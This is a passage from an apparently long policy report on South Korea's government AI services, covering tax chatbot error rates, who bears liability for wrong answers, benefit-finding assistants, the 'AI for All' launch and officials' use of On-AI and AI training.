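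Suppose two models each answered 70 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 59% would answer about 18 of the remaining 30 questions wrongly, and give partial answers or decline on the other 12. A model with a rate of 4% would give about one wrong answer. But a low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

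Rates can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so the newer model's later rate of 59% does not necessarily mean that it guesses more.

None of these figures measures how often public-service chatbots give wrong answers. A tax chatbot that can look up the rules should rarely have to rely on memory. The figures are relevant when the search finds nothing useful, because a model that tends to guess is probably riskier in those cases. An agency choosing a model could test this by asking questions that its approved documents do not answer and counting the refusals.

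### A worked example

Even a low error rate can affect many people. A hypothetical service that handles 1,000,000 consultations a year and gets 3% of them wrong, well below the British 10%, would give 30,000 wrong answers a year. If people acted on one in ten of those answers, the service would mislead 3,000 people.

The service could send staff the 200,000 questions it is least certain about. If these contain half the errors and staff answer them all correctly, 15,000 wrong answers remain and the number of people misled falls to 1,500. The table also shows two less favourable cases.

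| Assumed arrangement | Wrong answers | People misled |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers everything | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Staff take 200,000 questions at random and make no mistakes | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| Staff take the 200,000 least certain questions and make no mistakes | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| Staff take the 200,000 least certain questions and get 10% wrong | 35,000 | 3,500 |

The gap between the second and third rows shows the value of a system that can detect when its answers are likely to be wrong. If a model confidently answers "No" to a pensioner who has not mentioned their rent, it will not refer the question to anyone.

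The result in the last row is worse than having no staff at all. The AI gets 7.5% of the 200,000 difficult questions wrong, so handing them to staff reduces errors only if staff get a smaller share wrong. The workload is also considerable, equal to more than half of the roughly 370,000 consultations that human staff appear to have handled on the Korean tax line in May 2024.

### Is AI better than an unanswered phone?

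The Office of the Auditor General of Canada tested how accurately human staff answer general questions by placing 167 calls to the country's tax agency between February and May 2025. Agents gave accurate answers to 17% of the questions on individual tax, 54% of those on business tax and 56% of those on benefits, according to its report *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*. Just over 10 million of the year's 32 million calls reached an agent, and callers who chose to speak to one waited about 31 minutes on average.

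Canada's auditor general told reporters that the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered 33% of questions correctly, according to the Saskatchewan radio station CJME. The chatbot was more accurate than the agency's human agents on individual tax questions, but still wrong most of the time. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency’s contact centres* notes that agents were much more accurate on questions about a caller's own account, which suggests leaving those questions to people. Korean consultants may be far more accurate than Canadian ones, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them.

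The case for AI consultation is strongest when callers would otherwise get no answer, as happened with most calls to South Korea's tax line in May 2023. Someone who cannot get through may miss a deadline or give up a deduction. Even a service that is right nine times in ten would help most of those callers.

Callers who cannot get through know they still need an answer, and many will try again, ask an accountant or read the notice. People who get a confident wrong answer have little reason to keep looking. Comparing a chatbot's accuracy with getting no answer therefore misses part of the harm, and a fair test would follow people until their tax or benefit is settled.

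The tax service could run such a test during a filing season. When all consultants are busy, software would randomly assign callers to AI consultation or to a call back from a person the next day. The service could later check its records to see who filed on time, whose return needed correction and who paid a penalty. If 5% of people in the call-back group filed late, detecting a rate of 4% in the AI group would take about 6,700 callers in each group. The line handles far more callers than that every May. Testers should also put the same difficult questions to the AI and to consultants, and have experts grade the answers without knowing which came from whom.

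### Who pays for a wrong answer?

On 1 June, a chatbot might tell the freelance designer from the tax example that she has until 1 a.m. to file. She would then find the site closed at midnight and file the next day. The ordinary penalty for not filing on time is 20% of the tax, but the law halves it for people who file within a month. If she owed 2 million won in tax, she would face a penalty of 200,000 won plus a charge for late payment.

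Her first argument would be that she trusted the government. Article 12 of South Korea's General Act on Public Administration protects legitimate and reasonable trust in the administration, unless this would seriously harm the public interest or other people. The Framework Act on National Taxes also requires tax officials to act in good faith. But before applying this protection, courts look for an official statement of the agency's position and for evidence that the person relied on it without being at fault. The Tax Tribunal, which hears appeals against tax assessments, has treated answers from the tax service's consultation centre as guidance rather than an official position, and a chatbot's answer would probably have no greater legal weight.

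She could also ask to have only the penalty waived. Tax law waives penalties when a taxpayer has a justifiable reason for failing to meet a duty. But the Supreme Court has held that trusting a tax official's mistaken explanation is not enough when it plainly contradicts the law. Her case looks weak because an official notice gave the correct closing time. Taxpayers are better protected if they file according to the tax service's reply to a formal query about the law, but they can't get a reply late on the evening of the deadline.

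A claim for compensation would be harder still. The State Compensation Act makes the state liable when officials intentionally or negligently break the law in the course of their duties and cause damage. No official wrote the answer the designer received, so she would have to show that somebody was negligent in testing, updating or supervising the system. Her case would be much stronger if she could prove that the agency knew about the error and left the service running, as New York did.

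Disclaimers weaken all three arguments, because a person who has read "this answer may be wrong" has less reason to rely on it. GOV.UK Chat carries such a warning, and LITRG tells readers that the taxpayer remains responsible and suggests taking screenshots. Honest warnings are better than none, but it is awkward to advertise a service for questions about deductions and deadlines, as the Korean government has done, and then tell people not to depend on it.

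No Korean court seems to have ruled yet on wrong advice from a government AI system. In the nearest well-known case, a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement travel. "That can't happen to government," said Kevin Kim, the official responsible for New York City's business chatbot, in remarks The Markup published. The ruling does not bind Korean courts, and a tax agency, unlike an airline, cannot simply honour a wrong answer by waiving tax that the law requires.

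The National Assembly has started to ask about this, though mainly in connection with AI for All, which companies will run with government support. In October 2026 Kim Jang-gyeom, an opposition lawmaker, described an older person who gets wrong instructions for claiming the basic pension. *모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나* (서 and 안, 2026), an article on the news site iNews24, reports that he cited the Assembly's research service, which had concluded that the state could not easily compensate users directly. Several companies and models contribute to each answer, so the user may not know whom to sue.

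The Ministry of Science and ICT responded in November with a plan for terms of use that would require the companies to take complaints, investigate them and deal with compensation. The ministry is also considering giving users access to their conversation records as evidence (서, 2026, *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진*). Kim wants that access guaranteed by law. The government itself may be the provider of AI consultation in the five fields, and terms agreed with SK Telecom, Kakao and KT would not settle what it owes.

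A new law on AI and data in public administration took effect on 28 August 2026, giving public bodies a legal basis for using AI in policy and decisions. Critics say the law does not settle who is ultimately responsible or how a citizen can object (이, 2026, *공공기관도 AI로 정책 결정…책임은 누가 지나*, ZDNet Korea).

Wrong answers also cause problems for officials at the counter. According to Edaily's *챗GPT는 아니라던데?* (2026), an official at a community centre in Seoul rejected a subsidy application because documents were missing, and the resident objected that ChatGPT had given a different answer. The official could reply that ChatGPT does not speak for the government, but could not say the same of the government's own assistant.

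A modest remedy would be to give every user a dated copy of the answer and waive the penalty, but not the tax, for anyone who described their situation correctly and followed the answer in good faith. Officials could use the copy to detect false claims. If all 1,500 misled people in the worked example faced the designer's penalty of 200,000 won, waiving it would cost 300 million won per million consultations, less than the 400 million won that the tax service listed as the cost of its AI phone software in 2024.

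## Can one AI assistant find people the benefits they are owed?

The South Korean government can already tell many people which benefits they may qualify for. Since 1 December 2026, it has also applied for a few local benefits on behalf of people who agreed in advance. The AI Citizen Secretary, which is meant to bring these services together, is planned for 2027. For now, someone who loses a job has to apply for unemployment benefit without it.

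### From searching to being told

Korean governments and public organisations offer more than 10,000 services, worth about $77 billion, according to dgovkorea.go.kr's *Subsidy24, the Beginning of the Era of Digital Platform Government*. A working parent might need to take half a day off just to visit an office and find out about one of them. Jo's *Check All Government Subsidies I Can Receive at Once on Government24* described the ministry's early plan to search government records, with the consent of Government24 members, for subsidies they could receive.

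The benefits notifier now finds people the benefits they are owed. It had more than 4.15 million users by September, according to Seoul Shinmun's *몰라서 못 받는 일 없도록…AI가 ‘복지 혜택’ 찾아준다* (2026), and the ministry is adding guidance for situations such as looking for work, having a baby or moving house. DigitalToday reported a target of about 7,500 benefits by 2026.

There is some evidence that such messages work. The Ministry of SMEs and Startups used the messaging app KakaoTalk to tell 213,000 women with small businesses about a maternity benefit. Applications soon rose to more than 1.3 times their earlier level, according to Asia Economy's *Business Applications Surge by Up to 1.7 Times*. The business newspaper 헤럴드경제 reported that applications to local government programmes rose as much as 20-fold. A 20-fold rise could still be a small number of people if few had applied before, and an agency may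 still turn the new applicants down. But the increases suggest that many people had not known about the programmes.

### Joining three services

The name "Citizen Secretary" covers several services. The original sends notices to people's phones. In July 2025 people could subscribe to it through 17 apps, including KakaoTalk, Naver and financial apps, according to Financial News' *From the 19th, 'Gukmin Biseo' Provides Information on Consumer Coupons* (2025). The AI Citizen Secretary pilot opened in Naver and KakaoTalk on 9 March 2026. People can use it to request a certificate or book a public sports facility or meeting room, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service* (2026).

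Once the 2027 version combines the notices with Government24 and the benefits notifier, a person could receive a message about a benefit, ask about it and apply in one place. The ministry also plans to let people check and claim their national pension through private apps, according to its work report. To support this, the ministry was linking services from 325 organisations, DigitalToday reported. The OECD's *Delivering human-centred and proactive public services* praises the accessibility of Korean services but identifies integration as an area for improvement.

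The assistant will also need personal data. A new address may be enough to match someone with a grant for new residents, but most welfare benefits depend on income, assets and who lives in the household. 박's account of the August strategy does not specify which records the assistant will use or what consent form people will see.

The current services ask for permission separately. The certificate pilot requires users to prove their identity once, while automatic applications need advance consent. With a single assistant, asking for access to each kind of record separately would be better than asking for everything on the first day. It would mean more screens, but someone may be happy to share their address and not their bank balance.

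### What can a satisfaction figure show?

The ministry's two headline figures, 10,080 kinds of request for AI Government24 and 89.8% positive reactions for the AI Citizen Secretary, date from 26 May 2026. The first is the size of the catalogue. The pilot recommends a service and explains how to apply for it, so the figure is not the number of kinds of application people can complete by talking to it.

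The work report does not give the sample size for the 89.8% figure or the question people answered. The ministry has published better-documented surveys. *2024년 전자정부서비스 이용실태조사 요약보고서* describes a survey of 4,000 people aged 16 to 74 by the ministry and the National Information Society Agency, and explains how they adjusted the results to match the population. Even that survey left out people over 74, many of whom need welfare.

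A better survey of the assistant's users would still not show whether they were missing benefits. Someone who asks for a certificate and gets it in a minute has good reason to be satisfied, and may be just as satisfied if the assistant never mentioned a housing benefit they also qualify for, because they don't know about it. Satisfaction figures can show that a service is slow or confusing, but not that it failed to mention a benefit.

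The ministry could measure this directly. Caseworkers could review the circumstances of 1,000 users by hand and list every benefit each person was missing. If they found 400 missed benefits and the assistant had suggested 300 of them, it would have found 75%. They should also count the assistant's wrong suggestions, since each one could lead someone to waste time on an application.

Another difficulty is that most people seem to have used AI Government24 as a search box, and a search for "resident register" doesn't show whether someone has just lost their job. The pilot received 30.46 million queries in roughly its first three months, or just over one per user, according to 최's June article in the Electronic Times. About 93% of users typed keywords. Teenagers and younger children (10.8%) and people aged 60 and over (8.7%) were somewhat more likely to type full sentences.

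### Automatic applications

The pilot of automatic applications began on schedule. Once a person opts in through the benefits notifier, the system uses their records to check whether they qualify, applies on their behalf and lets them see the result (김, 2026, *출산축하금·입영지원금 신청 안 해도 받는다…정부24 자동 신청 도입*).

The pilot covers 19 local government benefits for pregnancy, birth, childcare, larger families, moving house and military enlistment. They include transport money for pregnant women in Incheon, a birth grant in Sejong, a grant for new residents in Gangneung and support for new conscripts in Pocheon. The 19 benefits are about 0.25% of the 7,500 the notifier was to cover.

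These are sensible benefits to start with. A birth, a move or an enlistment leaves a dated official record, and the conditions are probably simpler than those for income support. Success with them would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant can handle benefits that depend on changing income or an official's judgement. The ministry plans to review how it handles applications and how convenient people find the service, then add more benefits in stages. It should also count the eligible residents who never gave consent, because they may include the people who most need the service.

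### One worker, from job loss to payment

Suppose a forklift driver in Daejeon loses his job in December 2026 when his warehouse closes. His employer must tell the employment insurance system that he left and why. If the employer wrongly reports that he resigned, he will look ineligible for unemployment benefit, which normally goes only to people who did not choose to leave their jobs. A self-employed driver who lost his only client might have no such record.

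The next step depends on whether he has joined the Ministry of Health and Welfare's "welfare membership", which has sent members notices about possible benefits since 2021. Until 2026, the ministry checked members' income and assets only when they joined, so it missed people who became poor later. According to *South Koreans can now receive regular welfare service alerts through membership program* (Lee, 2026), it now checks twice a year. In the first round, it checked about 1.34 million people and planned to notify 530,000 households of some 790,000 possible benefits.

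Checking twice a year is much better than checking once, but the driver could still wait months for the next check. The match could also be wrong. If his brother has moved out but is still registered at the address, the system may count the brother's income. The records may also show last year's wages when the family is already living on its savings.

If the check does suggest a benefit, he gets a message through KakaoTalk, email or another channel. He may mistake it for a scam, and if his family shares the phone, it could reveal a job loss he has not told them about. Some people are also ashamed to claim welfare. He will get no message if he never joined, perhaps because he didn't want the government looking through his accounts.

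He then has to apply for unemployment benefit himself, because the December pilot does not cover job loss. The pilot does include a reduction in water bills for larger families in Daejeon. If he has agreed to automatic applications and meets the city's conditions, the government can apply for that reduction on his behalf.

For unemployment benefit, he generally needs at least 180 days of insured work in the previous 18 months. He has to register as a job seeker and apply through an employment centre, which checks his employer's report. He then normally waits seven days, and after that he has to keep showing that he is looking for work. For other welfare benefits, he can apply at a community centre or through an online portal, and an agency does its own review. Lee notes that the result of this review can differ from that of the automatic check.

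The AI Citizen Secretary could detect the employer's report, notify him within a day or two and fill in the form with information the government already holds. It should also show him the reason recorded for his departure, so that he can challenge a mistake before it delays his payment. The ministry has not announced that the assistant will do these things for unemployment benefit. A fast assistant also would not help him much if the employment centre still took weeks to review his case.

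### Finding people who never asked

The Ministry of Health and Welfare also searches for people who have not signed up for anything, which the law allows it to do without their consent. The search system followed the 2014 deaths of a mother and two daughters in Seoul's Songpa district, who had been receiving no welfare support. It looks for signs of hardship such as unpaid health insurance premiums, a cut-off electricity supply or overdue rent. By 2024 it used 47 kinds of data. It usually produces a list every two months of people at risk, whom local officials then contact.

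The system flagged about 1.3 million people in 2021. Roughly half received some kind of help, often a one-off service or private support rather than a regular state benefit. The rest will have included people who did not need help and people who refused it or could not be found, so the share who received help does not by itself show how accurate the system was.

An AI assistant can also identify the right people and still be unable to reach them. In August 2022 a mother and two adult daughters in poor health died in Suwon after falling behind on their health insurance premiums. They were still registered in the neighbouring city of Hwaseong, where an official visited their address and could not find them. More data might have led someone to the family sooner, but a correct phone number would probably have helped more than another indicator of poverty.

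Since 2024 the ministry has used automated phone calls to ask people on the lists initial questions, which leaves staff more time for visits. The city of Bucheon uses AI calls to tell vulnerable residents about welfare programmes. The government's smart city website, smartcity.go.kr (2026), reported a sharp increase in applications afterwards. This is encouraging, but a fair test would require calling some residents later than others and comparing how many in each group received a benefit. Calls also do little for people who have sold their phones or stopped answering unknown numbers.

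Going to people's homes still works. In 2026 the government paid 6.1 trillion won to help households cope with high oil prices, and officials took about 289,000 applications by visiting people who had trouble getting around.

Civil society groups object to how the government handles such data. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) raised concerns about privacy and consent in welfare systems that monitor older people's health, identify recipients and look for fraud. It also pointed out that nobody kept a complete list of public-sector AI systems. Under the rules for AI in online government services, agencies were only asked to "strive" to guarantee people's rights to refuse a service, object or ask for an explanation.

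The criticism about fraud is especially relevant to the new assistant because the same income records can show that a family is missing a benefit or that it has received too much. People with complicated lives may stay away if they think asking for help will start an investigation, even when they have done nothing wrong. The governments of Australia and the Netherlands did serious damage when they wrongly demanded benefits back.

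The Ministry of the Interior and Safety told Chang and colleagues that it was preparing a strategy for AI in the public sector and would write accompanying guidelines. Its August 2026 work report lists a draft ethics standard and a guide for agencies as responses to repeated outside criticism. These may improve how officials choose and run AI systems, but they do not in themselves give citizens a right to refuse. A simple additional safeguard would be a public promise not to use data from the benefits notifier in fraud investigations.

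### Disaster information in 22 languages

The ministry also wants to use the location-based version of National Safety 24, due in December 2026, to reach people in an emergency before they ask. During a flood, a Vietnamese factory worker could learn in her own language which road to avoid, without needing to know which agency had closed it.

This service mostly needs someone's location and the language they read, so it should not need their income or family records. The ministry could let people use it without logging in, which would help visitors and migrants who are wary of the authorities. The worker still needs a charged phone and a connection, and she has to let the app use her location. Translators should check the standard warnings in advance, because there is no time during a flood to correct a mistranslated instruction such as "go upstairs".

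### AI for All

The Ministry of Science and ICT's AI for All service may reach the public before the single AI Citizen Secretary does. 이's *과기부, 대국민 AI 브랜드 확정…15일 동시 출시* (2026) reported that three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, will launch their services together under one brand on 15 December 2026. The services run on Korean models, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026).

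*Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) describes the groups' different plans. Kakao's service works inside KakaoTalk and can use LG's models as well as Kakao's own. KT's service, Ieum, combines a general assistant with public services, education, finance and shopping. SK Telecom plans assistants that people can call or text, and that can handle identity checks, applications and payments. This approach seems the most useful for older people who have trouble with apps.

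The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the technology would be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid services, AsiaOne reported. But about 23 million Koreans already use generative AI, mostly foreign services. In September, Bae said the project would fail unless it was clearly different from those services, iNews24 reported. Help with benefits and certificates could set it apart, because foreign chatbots generally cannot look up a Korean's official records.

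### Who pays for it?

In July the government promised a service without charges or usage limits (Koh, 2026, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*). The companies were to keep the essential functions free even after using up their state-funded computing power, and to earn money from premium features (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). On 1 December President Lee said that charging a fee would be better than a completely free service, because people would then recognise its value. The government may return at least the amount of the fee in local currency (최, 2026, *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*).

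Vouchers and a "data dividend" are also under review, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). The dividend would reward people for sharing records of how they use AI. Those records could include questions about debt, illness or a lost job, and people short of money would have the strongest reason to share them. The government should at least exclude conversations about benefits from the scheme.

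Another doubt is whether the operators will have enough computing power. The government planned to give each one 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, calculated that this many chips could in theory serve about 18.4 million people a day. The estimate assumes a medium-sized model and four questions per person, each answered in 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce). Kakao is aiming for only 5 million monthly users by December, so the chips look sufficient for ordinary chat.

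Completing an application could use more tokens, because the assistant may have to read the rules, ask follow-up questions, fill in a form and check it. If each person used 20,000 tokens a day instead of 2,000, the same chips would serve about 1.84 million people. Larger models would reduce that number further. The companies can add their own chips, but Nam reported that it was unclear how they would cover the running costs.

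### Two assistants for the same certificate

AI for All will offer help with tax and certificates, which the ministry's services also offer or plan to offer.

| | The ministry's services | AI for All |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | In the AI Citizen Secretary pilot since March 2026 | Planned from 15 December 2026 |
| Tax | AI consultation from 2027 | Planned from 15 December 2026 |
| Benefits | Notifier running; automatic applications for 19 benefits in pilot | Kakao plans advice and help with applications |
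| Who runs it | The ministry, with Naver and Kakao in the pilot | SK Telecom, KT and Kakao groups |

The overlap is greatest in KakaoTalk, where a person could soon ask two government-backed assistants for the same certificate. 정 (2026), in *[모두의 AI③] 카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구⋯10월 시범 서비스* reported that Kakao sees its work on AI for All as an extension of its work with the ministry. In one of its examples, the assistant tells an older person about a benefit and then helps them apply. 정 later reported that Kakao said in October that users might be able to ask which benefits suit them and include where they live and their situation.

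Some competition is useful because people can try another service if one is down or hard to use, and SK Telecom's phone line may reach people whom the ministry's assistant misses. But the forklift driver could get a yes from one assistant and a no from the other, and he would not know which to believe. He might also have to give several companies access to his records. In *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시… 공공데이터 접근 권한 등 기준 정비해야*, 이 (2026) called for clear rules on such access, so that users can see what they have allowed an assistant to do and which information it has used.

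The two ministries could avoid most of these problems by sharing one eligibility check. The government would keep the driver's income records, run the check and send only the result to the assistant he had chosen. It already opens some services to private apps, and in June 2026 the Ministry of the Interior and Safety chose 21 more, including workers' compensation claims, according to Asia Economy's *Mobile Health Insurance Card Issuance and Workers' Compensation Claims Now Available* (2026). A shared check would still make mistakes, but the driver would get the same answer from every assistant, and officials would have only one set of rules to correct.

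## How will officials use AI, and what are the 20,000 specialists for?

On-AI already helps central government officials search for documents, draft reports and take meeting minutes. It had about 33,300 monthly users in September 2026. The ministry also wants 20,000 AI specialists across the civil service by 2030, but it has not published a definition of what they must be able to do. The evidence that officials use and like such tools is stronger than the evidence that offices get more done with them.

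### What On-AI does

On-AI combines a chatbot with email, messaging, file storage and video meetings on the government's internal network. Officials can ask it to find and summarise material or write the first draft of a report, Seoul Shinmun reported in October 2026. It can also record a meeting, summarise it and produce minutes to send to colleagues.

The mobile version, launched on 30 April 2026, lets staff send documents straight to a manager's smartphone, according to Asia Business Daily's *Even Document Transfers Were Difficult... Rigid Government Administration Transformed by AI*. Previously, to show a document to a manager on a business trip, an official would move it to an external network, email it to a phone and forward it through a commercial messenger such as Telegram. Users log in to the app with a mobile government ID, and it blocks screenshots and restricts saving files.

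That could speed up approvals considerably, but a secure messenger without AI would do the same. Evaluations of On-AI should therefore measure the chatbot's benefits separately from the phone app's.

The August strategy also includes help with legal review. A pilot "AI legal assistant" opened to all central and local government officials on 14 July. Three ministries developed it in about a month, including the Ministry of Government Legislation, which reviews draft laws. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the work went quickly because the government's shared AI platform could already retrieve legal texts.

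Like the chatbots for the public, the assistant can miss a relevant rule. For example, a café's right to put tables on the pavement may depend on the national Road Act, food hygiene rules and a city ordinance. An experienced official would notice if the assistant's draft covered only the Road Act, but a new one might not.

The legal assistant's answers come partly from Korean language models. In May 2026 DigitalToday reported that the government was bringing in models from Upstage, LG AI Research and Naver, and that domestic models were available on the shared platform. Upstage's model is to look for similar or duplicate projects and draft documents for the national research budget. DigitalToday also reported that the Ministry of Science and ICT planned to use AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps. The ministry would first use them for inspections of radio stations, electromagnetic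 certification, news clippings, and materials for the budget and the National Assembly.

### How far On-AI has spread

The ministry plans to have On-AI in 47 central agencies by the end of December 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Central agencies with On-AI |
|---|---|
| 30 April | 4 at the launch of the mobile service |
| 21 July | 9 |
| September | 20 |
| 13 October | 25 |
| December | 47 planned |

The July figure comes from 강 (2026), in *공공 업무플랫폼 '온AI' 확산 속도…삼성SDS·네이버, 47개 기관 놓고 경쟁*. The ministry added 16 agencies in the 12 weeks from then to mid-October, or 1.3 a week. To meet its deadline, it then had to add 22 more in about 11 weeks, or two a week. On 6 December the total of 47 agencies was still only planned, according to 최 (2026), in *공무원 3만3천명이 쓰는 '온AI'… 성과측정 없이 양에만 집중* (Financial News).

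Samsung SDS and Naver Cloud are competing to supply the agencies. Samsung offers Brity Works, according to Asia Business Daily's *Selected as the Official Collaboration Tool for "OnAI"*, and Naver offers Naver Works. Competition should help with price and quality, but an official who moves to another ministry may have to learn different tools.

최 reported that between 70% and 80% of staff used On-AI in the 20 agencies that had it in September. If that means monthly use, about 42,000 to 48,000 people had access. At the ministry itself, the average weekly access rate was only about 40%, according to 이데일리's *‘공무원 AI’ 확산 속도 내지만…주무부처 접속률 40%* (2026).

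Both figures can be correct, because a person who opens the system once in September counts as a monthly user but as a weekly user in only one week. Still, 40% is low for the ministry that runs On-AI and was among the first to get the mobile service. Access figures are also a weak measure of AI use, since an official may have logged in only to read a message.

### Tools that officials build themselves

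The AI Government Lab is for problems too small or too specific for a national system. Officials will put the tools they build there in a shared public store, according to 김 at HuffPost Korea. The legal assistant is in a separate, similarly named service, the On-AI Lab, where officials can try recent AI models in a chat window.

An official who was tired of watching live broadcasts built one tool that is already in trial use. It follows National Assembly and cabinet meetings and looks for the policies a user cares about (김, 2026, *국회 생방송 계속 볼 필요 없다…공무원이 AI로 만든 '국정ON'*). This is a good use of the approach because the person who built the tool knew exactly what was wasting time. A missed item is also fairly harmless if officials can still check the recording.

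A tool that calculates what citizens owe would need much more care. An official might build one for late-payment charges and share it with twelve other offices. If the rate changed a year later, after the official had moved to another post, as Korean civil servants often do, all thirteen offices could keep charging the old rate, each assuming that somebody else was maintaining the tool.

The shared store should therefore list each tool's current owner, the date of its last check and a set of test cases with known answers. If an owner leaves and nobody takes over, the ministry should withdraw the tool. The store would be smaller, but officials could trust the tools in it.

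### Documents that machines can read

AI tools also depend on how the government's files are formatted. According to its work report, the ministry introduced "AI-friendly" administrative documents in March 2026, the first in the government. When a table heading covers three columns, software that turns the table into plain text may attach the heading to only one of them. A language model could then give someone who lives alone the income limit for a couple. Simple tables, clear headings and complete sentences reduce that risk.

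Many documents are also hard to find. The Ministry of Planning and Budget plans to gather files from individual computers and messaging apps into one store and convert them into a form AI can use, according to Herald Business' *Ministry integrating administrative data, building AI-friendly platform*. The ministry calls the initiative "AI-ON", which is separate from On-AI. DigitalToday reported that a study for the Ministry of Science and ICT concluded that the ministry had to centralise its documents and build integrated search before it could expand its use of AI.

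That order makes sense, but putting everything in one place mixes drafts with final versions. If the store holds four drafts of a budget table and the final version, a search may return any of the five, so somebody has to mark which one is official. This dull work probably improves the answers more than a slightly better language model would.

The ministry's 2027 target is for one of the officials' AI tools to find the right supporting material 80% of the time, 최 reported. Officials will still have to look for missing material themselves. If a report needed five separate searches, each with an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 33% of the time.

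### Basic training and the 20,000 specialists

The ministry plans to give every civil servant a basic course and to train a much smaller group as specialists. South Korea has roughly 1.2 million public officials, including teachers and police officers, so 20,000 specialists would be about one in 60.

Some basic training predates the strategy. In 2023 the ministry published a guide to using ChatGPT safely, with sample prompts for finding information, drafting, translating, writing code and working in Excel. In 2024 it ran courses on introducing AI services, according to the OECD. But public institutions told the OECD that they needed more skilled people and struggled to compete with private employers for them. Training existing staff is a sensible response, although the best of them may then leave for private employers.

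The work report gives the number of specialists and the deadline but doesn't define what a specialist must be able to do. The closest existing model is the "AI champion", a title that the ministry awards to officials with practical AI skills. In September 2026 eight more officials received it, including staff from the unification and foreign ministries. *AI로 일하는 공무원들…행정현장에서 혁신 이끈다* (남, 2026) reports that officials with no background in programming were finding repetitive tasks, building tools to automate them and sharing the results.

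Champions also teach other people. In the city of Hwaseong, they started study groups that grew to seven teams with 32 members, according to Asia Business Daily's *48 Public Officials Begin 'AI Champion Advanced Program'* (2026). The advanced course, which began in May with 48 officials, covers AI agents and "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and AI writes the code. This lets many more people build software, but they may not be able to tell when the code is unsafe.

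The ministry had trained about 500 champions by August 2026. The work report lists them separately from the 20,000 specialists and does not state whether they count towards the target. If they do, the ministry would have to train another 19,500 people by the end of 2030, or about 4,500 a year from the end of August 2026. If they don't, it would have to train about 4,600 a year.

The standard for awarding the specialist title matters far more than the starting number. Training 4,500 specialists a year in classes of 48, as in the advanced course, would require about 94 classes. The ministry could reach the total much more easily by awarding the title after a short online course, but the title would then mean little.

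A practical examination would protect the standard. Each candidate could take a real task from their office, build a tool for it and test it on cases they had not seen. They would then have to explain when the tool fails and hand it over to a colleague who had not helped build it. Some candidates should also be able to pass by showing, with evidence, that a task is unsuitable for AI.

Training alone may not change what people do at work. *The Multilevel Effects of Organizational and Individual Readiness on the Utilization of Generative AI*, Park Young-min's survey of officials in Korean municipalities, found that current use was more strongly linked to the organisation's readiness, while plans to use AI later were more strongly linked to the individual's. A survey like this cannot prove causation, partly because keen users may rate their organisation more favourably. But the result fits the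 common experience of returning from a course with ideas and finding that the office lacks both the software and the time to try them.

### Do officials save time, and does more work get done?

The largest British trial relied on officials' own estimates of the time they saved. From October to December 2024, the Government Digital Service had 20,000 officials in 12 organisations use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, published in June 2025, put the average saving at 26 minutes a day and found that 82% of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

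If On-AI's 33,300 users each saved 26 minutes a day, they would free up about 14,400 hours daily, equal to the working day of 1,800 officials. If they each saved five minutes, the total would equal the working day of about 350 officials. The ministry therefore needs to know which figure is more accurate before it bases any staffing decision on On-AI.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at what people produced. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences over the same three months and published its evaluation in August 2025. The evaluation found that 72% of users were satisfied, but on average users turned to Copilot only a little more than once per working day. The evaluators also watched people do set tasks with and without it.

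Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although they saved very little time on emails. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. In Excel, they analysed data more slowly and less accurately than people without Copilot. The evaluators found no robust evidence that time savings had made the department more productive.

The detailed results are a poor guide to On-AI because few people took part in the observed tasks and today's models are far better at spreadsheets than those of 2024. The design is still worth copying, because the time an official saves by producing bad slides quickly is lost when a colleague has to correct them.

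Randomised trials outside government also help explain the gap. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon and colleagues gave an AI assistant to a random half of 6,000 office workers and used software records to measure how workers spent their time, instead of asking them how much they saved. People who used the assistant spent about three hours less on email each week. Time in meetings did not change significantly, perhaps because one person with an assistant cannot shorten a meeting for everyone else.

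People can also be wrong about their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. Newer tools might well speed developers up, but the trial is still a good reason to be careful with the British figure of 26 minutes.

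Saving time on one task may have little effect on the organisation, even if the saving is estimated accurately. Suppose AI cuts the time to draft a permit decision from two hours to one, but the draft then waits four days for a director's approval. The official saves an hour, but the applicant barely benefits. On-AI's mobile app might help that applicant more than its chatbot. According to 최, the OECD made the same general point about time savings and productivity in a report of 30 November 2026, and urged governments to evaluate service quality, fairness and public trust as well.

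Korea has at least one promising result from a narrower task. The OECD reported that a system that helps officials prepare documents for buying software cut preparation time by 70%, with 99.9% accuracy on compliance with the rules. The OECD does not describe a comparison group, so easier cases or better templates could explain part of the saving. Still, these documents follow fixed rules, so mistakes are easier to detect than in a policy report.

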